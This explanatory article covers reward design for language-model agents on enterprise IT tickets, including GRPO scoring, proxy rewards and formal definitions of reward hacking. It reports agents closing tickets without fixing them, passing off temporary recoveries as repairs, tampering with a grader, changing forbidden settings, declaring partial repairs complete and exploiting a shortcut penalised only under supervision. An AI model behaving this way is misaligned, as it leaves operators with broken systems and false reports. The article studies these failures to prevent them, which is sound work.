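# Reward functions for language-model agents on multi-step enterprise tasks

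## How a language-model agent is scored on an enterprise task

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in software. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search or a database query, reads the result, and continues calling tools until it stops. Companies use these agents to handle IT tickets, customer complaints and business records. To train an agent or compare two of them, engineers give each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Most problems with rewards arise because anything the score leaves out can get worse during training.

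### One ticket from start to finish

In an invented support ticket, finance staff report that the invoice page hangs and then shows an error. The agent opens the ticket and searches the company's knowledge base, where an old article recommends restarting the invoice service. But the agent then queries the logs and finds that the database is refusing connections because somebody lowered the connection limit the day before. The agent raises the limit, writes a short resolution note and closes the ticket.

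The environment consists of the ticket system, the knowledge base, the logs, the database and the invoice service. A run (also called a rollout, episode or trajectory) is one attempt at the ticket, from opening to closing. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing the next action from what it has read so far. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides those actions into plain text, which doesn't change the environment, and tool calls, which either fetch information or change something in the environment. In this example, the search and the log query fetch information, while raising the limit and closing the ticket change the environment.

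After the run, a program or a model scores it. A verifier is a program that checks whether the run succeeded, for instance by requesting the invoice page and reading the ticket's status. A judge is a language model that scores another model's output, for instance by rating how clear the resolution note is. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists another source of reward, a scoring model that engineers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. It also notes that the reward typically comes only at the end, with zero for every step before it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 repair tasks on live business software. The average attempt took 68 steps, and the verifier returned a single pass or fail for the whole attempt.

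Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a guide to one widely available set of training tools, describes a simple setup. The training software creates a separate copy of the environment for each run, gives the model the environment's functions as tools, and returns the result of each call until the model stops using the tools. A reward function then reads whatever the environment has stored.

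### From a score to a change in the model

A common way to train on such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares several runs at the same task with one another. Suppose the policy attempts the invoice ticket four times from the same starting state. One run restores the page and earns 1. The other three fail and earn 0. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives the formula for the advantage of run *i*, the amount by which it beat its group:

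A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean reward is 0.25, so the successful run is 0.75 above the mean and each failed run is 0.25 below it. The squares of these differences add up to 0.75. Dividing by four gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the successful run an advantage of +1.73 and each failed run −0.58. Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gives +1.5 and −0.5. The worked example in Twinkle's *GRPOAdvantage* only subtracts the mean, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the text and tool calls in the successful run and lowers the probability of those in the other three.

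| Rewards of four runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, then −0.58 three times |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 three times, then −1.73 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 43.3 | +1.73, then −0.58 three times |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | all zero |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | all zero |

A reward of 100 has the same effect as a reward of 1, because training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows in proportion. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that, provided no other term in the training objective competes with the reward, much the same is true even without the division, because the usual optimizer rescales its own steps.

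When all four runs in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal, whether the runs all succeeded or all failed. If the policy solves a hard ticket 5% of the time, about 81% of groups of four contain no success (0.95 to the fourth power) and so don't contribute to training. The signal also disappears when the average reward reaches 1.0, according to a chapter on GRPO published by Manning. This is true even when the verifier is wrong. If all four runs close the ticket through the same loophole and earn 1, the group does nothing to correct the policy.

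The advantage also applies to the whole run, so the search that turned up a useless article gets the same +1.73 as the change that fixed the database. According to Zhang and colleagues, working out which tool call in a long sequence deserved the credit is a largely unsolved problem.

The loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimises, reveals little about progress under GRPO, although people who have trained other kinds of model will expect it to fall. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, whether the policy solves one ticket in four or three in four. At the first update on a fresh group, the reward part of the loss is therefore also zero if each run carries the same total weight. The update can still change the model, because each advantage multiplies a different gradient, one for each run's text, and the results do not generally cancel. Fontana and colleagues also work through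 other weightings. If every token (a word or piece of one) counts equally, the loss reflects whether the better runs were longer. They conclude that nobody should use the loss to monitor progress. In a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the final logged loss was 0.0000217, almost exactly the penalty for drifting away from a reference model (0.00055 × 0.04), while the logged gradients showed that training was still changing the model.

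People training an agent monitor the mean reward, the spread of rewards within groups, and the share of groups with no spread, which Hugging Face's trainer logs. They also read transcripts, because the mean reward rises just as smoothly when the policy has found a loophole. For example, a run that silences the alarm and closes the ticket can look like a success on the reward curve, but the transcript contains the command that silenced the alarm.

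### What the company wants, what it rewards and what it tests

The finance department wants to be able to open invoices today and next week, with none missing and nothing else broken. No program measures all of that, so engineers use a proxy reward, a stand-in that might be 1 if the ticket is closed and the invoice page loads at that moment. A held-out evaluation is a measure of success that is separate from the reward and never used for training. For this ticket, engineers could restart the service, send it fresh traffic for a few minutes, and compare every other setting with a copy from before the run.

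Fu and colleagues built their verifier this way. It keeps traffic running for 180 seconds after the agent finishes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks for changes outside the permitted scope. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,948 failed. In 782 of those failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared the job done but did not survive a restart or the next trigger, so a reward computed at that point would have missed the defect.

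The held-out evaluation is also a proxy. Although the agent was not trained on it, it can be wrong in the same way as the reward. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of agents that fix bugs in code, concludes that weak test suites inflate reported success rates and limit the rewards that depend on them. The evaluation is useful only where it checks something that the reward does not. If both check only whether the page loads, for example, they will miss the same failures.

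### Mistakes, reward hacking and tampering

Suppose the agent follows the old article, restarts the invoice service and closes the ticket while the page still fails. The verifier requests the page, gets an error and returns 0. This is an ordinary mistake, in which a bad outcome gets a low reward. As long as another run in the group scores higher, GRPO makes the policy less likely to repeat the mistake.

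Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not bring about the wanted outcome, or harms it (the next section has the formal definition). Suppose the page recovers for a few minutes after every restart. An agent can restart the service, wait until the page loads, and close the ticket. It earns a reward of 1, but the page soon fails again and nobody can open an invoice. The definition does not require intent. The first such run may be a mistake that happened to pass, but if the other three runs in its group fail, its advantage is still +1.73. After enough such groups, the policy usually makes the same mistake.

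An agent tampers with the reward when it interferes with the process that computes it. The agent edits the verifier's script, the log that the verifier reads, or the stored score, so the state of the invoice page no longer matters. Fu and colleagues report that an agent gained the access needed to do this in an earlier version of their tasks, when a flaw in the environment let it run its own commands on the part of the system that did the grading. A stricter check can catch the restart trick, but it won't help against an agent that can rewrite the check.

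Sorting real runs into these categories is harder than defining them. Fu and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run scoring at least 0.3 counted as an attempt at hacking, which included probing for solution files. A run scoring at least 0.85 counted as an exploit, such as deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a durable repair. An exploit that also passed the verifier counted as successful. They found attempts across all the models they tested, but different judge models agreed poorly in some cases, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

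### Why operational work is hard to score

A program can score a school mathematics problem by comparing the agent's answer with the correct one, but an agent working on an IT ticket makes lasting changes to a system. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes low-risk, read-only queries from operations that are hard to undo, such as writes, deployments and payments. Correcting the original fault also does not always repair the damage it caused. In 507 of the failures in Incident-Arena, duplicate or inconsistent records created by the fault were still there at the end. A checker that looks only at the faulty setting will miss both this damage and any other lasting changes the agent made.

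The agent sees only part of the situation. Zhang and colleagues write this as *o_t = O(s_t)*, where *s_t* is the state of the environment at step *t* and *o_t* is what the agent observes of it. For the invoice ticket, the logs show refused connections but not why somebody lowered the limit, which might have been to protect another service. Finding out the reason is part of the agent's job, but a check on the final state cannot distinguish an agent that found out from one that guessed right. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built a benchmark of 2,500 complaint scenarios and found that even capable agents were poor at gathering information and often offered compensation too early. A reward based on how pleased the customer sounds could well encourage agents to offer compensation too early.

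Several different repairs may be acceptable, so rewarding agents for following one reference solution can misjudge their attempts. In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues had a usable record of actions for 2,967 attempts, of which 1,638 contained every action in the reference solution. A reward for matching the reference would have gone to all 1,638, but 672 of them failed, about half only because the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Another 73 attempts passed without every reference action and would have gone unrewarded. Hugging Face advises checking the final state where possible and leaving the path to the agent.

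A repair can fix the fault and still be forbidden. For example, the agent may be allowed to raise the connection limit up to a ceiling but not to change the database's memory settings. Fu and colleagues counted 448 failures in which the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. Of the 439 with a detailed record, 261 involved a setting in a different subsystem from the fault. Instructions rarely state every boundary. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ji and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents with underspecified instructions for running software overstepped a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs.

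A run can also end with the agent handing the ticket to a person, which is sometimes the right outcome. Agents do not reliably recognise when a repair is incomplete: on the Incident-Arena tasks with more than one fault, they declared 549 of 595 partial repairs complete. But the reward for a handover is hard to set. Suppose a successful repair earns 1, a failed one earns 0 and a handover earns *h*. A policy that maximises its expected reward will then attempt the repair whenever its chance of success is above *h*. At *h* = 0 it attempts every ticket it has any chance of resolving, and at *h* = 0.9 it hands over every ticket it has less than a 90% chance of resolving. If a failed repair instead earns −1 and a handover 0.3, the break-even chance *p* satisfies 2*p* − 1 = 0.3, so *p* is 65%. Whether 65% is the right threshold depends on what a bad change to the database would cost the company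 and what an engineer's hour costs, and the company has to supply both figures.

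## Proxy rewards and when they stop tracking success

Engineers usually pick a proxy reward because it has correlated with the outcome they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter journeys among human drivers. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps never arrived. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour did not show that the proxy would fail in that case.

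### An invented example with two policies

Suppose policy A receives 100 tickets and fixes 57. It closes 60, including those 57, and leaves the other 40 open for a person. Policy B closes all 100 on arrival and fixes 5.

Rewarding closed tickets can fail even when closures closely track fixes in existing records. In A's records, 95% of closed tickets were actually fixed, and the correlation between "closed" and "fixed" across all 100 tickets is 0.94. But a reward of 1 per closed ticket gives A 60 points and B 100, so training on it pushes the policy from A towards B. Under GRPO, a run that closes a hard ticket without fixing it earns 1, while runs in which the agent is still investigating earn 0. By the time the policy behaves like B, only 5% of closed tickets are fixed, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

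A scoring model trained on people's choices has the same weakness. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the scoring model learns from a finite set of examples and has to extrapolate as training moves the policy further from them.

The obvious fix is to subtract points when a user reopens a ticket. Let *c* be the penalty and *q* the share of falsely closed tickets that users reopen. A false closure then earns 1 − *qc* on average. A has 3 false closures and B has 95, so A scores 60 − 3*qc* and B scores 100 − 95*qc*. A scores higher than B once *qc* exceeds 40/92, or about 0.43.

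That threshold is too low, however. Consider policy C, which does all of A's work and then closes the remaining 40 tickets unfixed.

| Average penalty per false closure (*qc*) | A (57 fixed) | B (5 fixed) | C (57 fixed, 43 false closures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 58.8 | 62 | 82.8 |
| 0.8 | 57.6 | 24 | 65.6 |
| 1.2 | 56.4 | −14 | 48.4 |

When the expected penalty *qc* is 0.8, the reward ranks A above B but still ranks C highest, because each false closure adds 0.2 points. Closing tickets without fixing them lowers the reward only when *qc* is above 1. If users reopen 40% of false closures (*q* = 0.4), the penalty *c* has to be more than 2.5 points.

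The penalty also relies on *q* staying the same, and the agent can change it. In the last row of the table, the penalty is 1.5 and the reopening rate is 80%. If B adds a line to its closing message asking users to file a new ticket for any further trouble, and the rate drops to 10%, B's score rises from −14 to about 86. Each new ticket also gives B another one to close. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) includes letting issues come back as new tickets among its written examples of shortcut reasoning, though this is an illustration, not a record of what an agent did. There is some evidence that models shift in this way. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that when the experimenters blocked one exploit, models moved to whichever gaps still earned reward.

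Reopenings also miss any damage that users don't notice, such as duplicate records, and any fault that returns after the counting period ends.

### The usual operational measures

Service desks staffed by people have long used proxy measures. Kyndryl's *hidden cost of tech disruptions* (2026) lists common ones, including tickets closed per agent, time to close and cost per ticket, and notes that these figures omit the time everyone loses waiting for a repair. The Service Desk Institute's *Measuring and Making the Most of Metrics 2018* (2018) warns that staff may care more about meeting a target than about service quality. Atlassian's *first call resolution* describes staff who feel pressure to close tickets too early, and IFS's *What's Wrong with the First Call Resolution Metric?* describes tickets closed on the first call without a real fix, which inflates the metric. These are general remarks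 from suppliers and an industry body, and none includes data on how often these problems occur.

| Proxy | Cheapest way to raise it without fixing anything | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Close every ticket on arrival | Atlassian and IFS, on human staff |
| Time to resolution | Close early, or leave slow tickets open so that they never enter the average | BMC, on time pressure among human staff |
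| Deflection from human staff | Make a person hard to reach until the user gives up | Reasoning only |
| Customer rating | Offer compensation, or ask only contented users for a rating | Ng and colleagues saw early offers of compensation, though not under this reward |
| Word overlap with a reference answer | Reuse the reference's words around a wrong fact | Reasoning only |
| Stated confidence | Always claim to be certain | Reasoning only |

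Time to resolution usually means an average over closed tickets. If ten tickets take 10 minutes each and ten take four hours each, an agent that fixes all twenty averages 125 minutes, while one that never touches the slow ten averages 10 minutes. BMC, a software company, quotes a service-desk worker who described the choice between searching for existing knowledge and meeting the time target as "a gamble".

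Deflection is the share of requests that never reach a human, so a user who gave up counts the same as one who got help. An agent can raise closure, speed and deflection together by closing every ticket on arrival, so a reward that sums the three is no safer than any one of them.

Word overlap fails even on short, relevant answers. If the reference note reads "raised the limit from 100 to 200" and the agent writes "raised the limit from 200 to 100", the two contain the same words. A language-model judge would probably catch the swapped numbers, but judges have their own biases.

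An experiment suggests that a reward based on reference answers can leave out a lot. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) used GRPO to train customer support agents against unreliable replies from human operators. When the core of the reward was an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) and there were no penalties, the hallucination rate was 26.7%. Multiplying that reward by a factor based on how well the answer followed the company's rules lowered the rate to 17.2%, while the score for meeting the customer's intent barely changed, from 60.2 to 59.1. These figures only compare rewards, so they don't establish that training on the F1 score made hallucination worse than it was before training.

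A reward for stated confidence has to compare that confidence with the result. The standard method is to penalize the squared difference between them, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with a 70% chance of success minimizes its average penalty by saying 70%, which gives a penalty of 0.21. But an agent that deliberately fails and says 0% gets no penalty. A calibration score used alone therefore rewards deliberate failure more than an honest attempt with an uncertain result.

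### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. Write *J*(π) for the expected return of policy π, meaning the reward it collects on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

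A proxy reward is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A reward for closing tickets is hackable because one policy can close more tickets than another while fixing fewer of the reported problems.

Their main result is that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. A simplified proxy that omits some of the true reward's distinctions between policies but still ranks some above others can therefore be hacked.

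A mixed policy shows why. For each ticket, policy M tosses a weighted coin that makes it act as a perfect policy, which fixes and closes every ticket, 58.5% of the time and do nothing otherwise. On average, it closes 58.5 tickets in 100 and fixes all of those. Policy A closes 60 but fixes only 57, so it earns a higher closure reward than M even though the company is better off with M. Three false closures in 100 are therefore enough to make the reward hackable, even without policy B. Adjusting the coin's weight produces such a mixture whenever a policy's closures and fixes differ. This argument needs a policy that tosses the coin once per ticket and sticks to the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that choose afresh at every step, and also for the smaller set of policies that already score close to the best on the proxy, so discarding low-scoring policies does not solve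 the problem.

When the set of policies is finite, a proxy can leave out part of the true reward without ever reversing the true order. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much. The first proxy also fails once the robot may act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten scores 0.9 on that proxy and is worth 1.9, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1.

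Skalse and colleagues also prove that for a finite set of policies some informative unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy that distinguishes the two policies can only agree with the true order or reverse it.

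The theorem offers limited encouragement to a designer who needs only a few policies, such as one choosing between five finished agents. It guarantees that some suitable proxy exists, but ticket closure may not be one, and the designer still has to compare the agents on true outcomes to find out. The guarantee also does not extend to training, which adjusts the model's probabilities in small steps and can pass through an unlimited number of policies. A designer can, however, remove options. If the ticket system blocks closure while the invoice page is failing, policy B is no longer available for those tickets.

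The result also doesn't measure how likely or how harmful hacking is. The definition treats a difference of 1.5 fixes per 100 tickets between policies A and M the same as the collapse from A to B. The paper calls its definition arguably too strict and says that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Hacking measured from a starting policy

Laidlaw and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing test with one that starts from a base policy, such as the model before training or typical human behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy:

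J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

With A as the base policy, closure is a proxy with *r* = 0.94, and B is reward hacking because it fixes 5 tickets in 100, fewer than A's 57. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. The exact opposite of the true reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't count it as a proxy at all. They also ignore small reversals, such as the one between A and M, because they ask only whether training made things worse. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the base policy. If the base policy had fixed 4 tickets in 100, B would count as an improvement.

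They also prove how far a correlation can be trusted. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. In the ticket example, treat each ticket as a single choice between fixing and closing it, closing it unfixed, and leaving it open. A makes these choices 57%, 3% and 40% of the time, and B makes them 5%, 95% and 0% of the time. This gives a χ² of about 29. B's proxy gain is 0.82 standard deviations, and the formula allows a true loss of up to 1.09. The actual loss is 1.05. Even a correlation of 0.94 gives almost no protection when the policy moves this far.

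Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone reduced the true reward. They then retrained with a penalty based on χ².

| True reward (higher is better) | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
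| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column reports the best penalty strength for each environment. Finding that strength requires a measure of the true reward, which a company may not have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition by training against a set of plausible proxies instead of one.

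### How optimisation wears a proxy out

Two experiments from 2022 shaped expectations about how this failure develops. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies in four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights, as a reward for handling IT tickets would if its penalty for reopened tickets were too small. Some measured the wrong thing, as the ticket reward would if it counted closed tickets instead of repairs. Others covered only part of the system, as it would if it checked only the faulty service.

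The experimenters then trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. True reward fell as size increased in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, so measurements on small networks would have given little warning. In one traffic task, small networks merged the car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp.

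Pan and colleagues also checked whether a poor correlation between proxy and true reward explained the failures. They measured the correlation over 30 runs, once early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. It was lower in the trained policies but still strongly positive in most cases, so a strong correlation across runs doesn't rule out reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models that answer written instructions. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. When they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the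 proxy score kept climbing.

They fitted formulas to the gold score *R*. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the result was

R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The experimenters chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

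Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy model learned from. Random error in the proxy cannot explain it. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects for lucky noise, but the expected true score still rises with the proxy. When the noise and the true score have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. In a ticket system, occasional mistakes in recording closures would therefore waste some training, but a reliable way to close tickets without fixing them could cause training to make the agent worse.

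Policy size mattered little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' findings, although two sizes are limited evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from people's choices without a separate scoring model. How the damage depends on the amount of labelled data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it, so a company can't use their formulas to work out how many more labels to buy.

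### Tests on newer models and agents

Recent experiments do not support a simple rule that more capable models hack rewards more. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small text-based grid worlds. The models received an observed reward, while a hidden score measured the behaviour the experimenters wanted. Before training, the models did badly on both, without the kind of gap that appeared later. In a boat race that rewards crossing arrow tiles, the trained models stepped back and forth over a single tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. No run in the groups GRPO compared completed a lap, so it had no better run to reinforce.

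In another grid, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden score. The 14-billion-parameter model did better on the task itself, reaching about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, but the gap between the two was still about 15 points. These worlds involve no business tools, and the prompts left out the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one large untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so an agent given a clear ticket may behave better than these results suggest.

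*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on long programming tasks, using both visible and held-out tests. The gap between scores on the two sets was smaller for stronger models, but never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar decline in models that process images as well as text. Under a reward that took the correct answer into account, the rate of hacking fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion. With ambiguous training data, it fell from 30.6% to 15.8%.

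The difference from Pan and colleagues' results may depend on how much reward an honest solution earns. A stronger coding agent can pass the visible tests by writing a sound program, so skill raises its scores on both the visible and held-back tests. In the traffic task, stopping the car earned more reward than merging it, and greater skill led the network to that exploit. The closure reward resembles the traffic task when some tickets are too hard to fix, since an agent that fixes 57 tickets can still earn 43 more points by closing the rest without fixing them. In *SpecBench*, both strong and weak models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, and only the held-back tests separated them.

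## Long and irrelevant answers that earn reward

Text is the easiest part of an agent's work to score. A program can count the characters in a resolution note, check its format or compare its words with a reference answer without touching the live system. *When my RL agent started writing about Star Wars instead of fixing servers* (Basha, 2026) describes a model that collected this kind of reward while ignoring the ticket. Yahid Basha, who works on a document-search system at Verizon, wrote the post for a hackathon in April 2026. It is a single, unreviewed self-report, so its figures are only weak evidence for any explanation.

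### The Star Wars answers

Basha wanted to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to triage IT tickets. His first design gave it seven tools: three to search, three to open the results and one to submit a resolution. GRPO was supposed to teach it which searches to make. After about four hours, he found that the training software wasn't passing the tool descriptions to the model, so it was choosing actions without them. He tried three workarounds, and none produced a clean run.

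Basha then noticed that the loss was flat and the rewards were oddly stable, so he read some of the outputs. The model was writing about the history of cinema, the making of the first Star Wars film and George Lucas's relationship with 20th Century Fox. Basha describes the final submission as empty but also says its resolution field held film trivia. These can't both be literally true, but in either case the submission contained no fix.

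He blames a reward for concise answers. Let *n* be the number of characters in the output. Basha wanted to discourage both stubs and padding, and the simplest function that does so is

r_intended(n) = 1 if 200 ≤ n ≤ 400, otherwise 0

The function he actually ran rewarded the two ends:

r_actual(n) = 1 if n < 200 or n > 400, otherwise 0

(He gives the limits but not the amounts, so the 1 and 0 are placeholders.) He attributes the mistake to inverted logic in one branch, and reversing a single condition does turn the first function into the second.

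| Output | Characters | Intended reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Restarted it." | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| A note with the cause and the fix | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| An essay on Star Wars | 2,000 | 0 | 1 |

If a group of four responses contains three essays and one useful note, the essays each get a reward of 1 and the note gets 0. The note then has an advantage of −1.73, so training makes it less likely.

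The bug explains why long outputs earned reward, but not why they were about films. Two thousand characters on any subject would have earned the same. The missing tool descriptions may be part of the explanation, because a model that doesn't know it can search a knowledge base could wander off the subject before any training. Once every run in a group is longer than 400 characters, they all earn the same reward and nothing pushes the model back towards the ticket. That would also account for the stable rewards. (The flat loss is weak evidence of anything, as Basha himself points out later in the post.)

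Running the untrained model on the same faulty prompt would be an easy way to distinguish the two causes. If it already writes film history, the length reward only failed to correct that behavior. If it writes about the ticket, training caused it to stop doing so.

### The redesign

With the deadline that afternoon, Basha dropped the searching. He describes the new version as training the model to read well instead of search well. The prompt contains the ticket and several articles he retrieved beforehand, some relevant and some distractors. The model gives one answer per ticket, with four fields: a resolution, a list of cited articles, a confidence score and a yes-or-no flag for escalating to a person.

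He trained on 50 tickets for 200 steps, with eight answers per step. Six components scored each answer.

| Component | What it rewards | Steps 1–10 | Steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Confidence that matches correctness | 0.528 | 0.977 |
| Parsimony | An answer shorter than the ticket | 0.246 | 0.940 |
| Citation grounding | Citing only articles in the prompt | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Resolution quality | Word overlap with a reference answer | 0.162 | 0.181 |
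| Format | Valid structure | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Repetition | No loops or copied text | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Basha concludes from the table that reinforcement learning can fix how a model behaves, including its confidence, brevity and citations, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so resolution quality stays flat. He also argues that six reward components are safer than one, because an answer that exploits one of them loses points on the others.

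All of these figures are training rewards. Basha didn't test the model on tickets it hadn't trained on, and a technical fault stopped him from comparing it with a 72-billion-parameter model. The checks below, which aren't from his post, test whether a model that had learned nothing useful could have produced the same table.

### How a useless answer scores on the six components

Basha calls the calibration component "Brier-style", which normally means 1 minus the squared difference between confidence and result. If a share *p* of the answers is correct and the model always states the same confidence *c*, its average reward is

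1 − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]

The best constant is again the true success rate, *c* = *p*, which earns a reward of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). When fewer than half of the answers are right, this reward rises as the model gets worse.

| Share of answers correct | Confidence stated every time | Average calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.84 |
| 2.3% | 69% | 0.53 |
| 2.3% | 2% | 0.98 |

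The last two rows come close to Basha's 0.528 and 0.977. A model that is nearly always wrong could produce his headline result by lowering its stated confidence from 69% on every ticket to 2% on every ticket, without learning to tell good answers from bad ones. The same can happen if the component measures correctness by the word-overlap score. The model's stated confidence would then fall from a little over 80% on every ticket to 18%.

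Constant low confidence is less misleading than constant high confidence. But Basha describes the gain as the difference between an agent that confidently misroutes an urgent incident and one that escalates when it is uncertain, and the figures don't support that. None of the six components, as he describes them, scores the escalation flag. If a company escalated every ticket below some confidence level, a model that always reported 2% would send every ticket to a person. Average confidence, reported separately for right and wrong answers, would show whether the model had learned to distinguish them. Averages of 80% and 10% would mean that it had, while 2% for both would mean that it had only learned to report low confidence.

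The parsimony rule is even easier to satisfy. "Restarted it." is shorter than almost any ticket, and so is an empty string. The rule also wrongly ties the length of the answer to the length of the ticket. If a ticket reads only "VPN down", the answer must describe the fix in fewer than eight characters.

Basha defines citation grounding so that citing any article in the prompt earns credit, even a distractor. Yet he attributes the swings in this score to the model sometimes picking a distractor, which shouldn't lower the score under that definition. Either the component also checks relevance or the zeros have another cause, such as an empty citation list. He says he has published the reward functions with the environment, and his Hugging Face profile lists the environment and the trained model, so readers can check the code to find out which explanation is right.

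The rise in grounding may also be noise. Basha reports that the average for a single step swings between 0 and 1 throughout training. If every step averaged either 0 or 1, the mean of the first ten steps would have a standard error of about 0.14, more than the whole reported gain of 0.106. Values in between would make the error smaller, but ten steps is still a small baseline, particularly if each step covers only one ticket.

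Suppose the six components have equal weight and a maximum of 1 each. A model that submits "Restarted it." for every ticket, cites the first article in the prompt and states a confidence of zero would score 0 for resolution quality. If the answer is wrong, it would score 1 on each of the other five, for a total of 5.0. The component averages at the end of Basha's training add up to 4.94.

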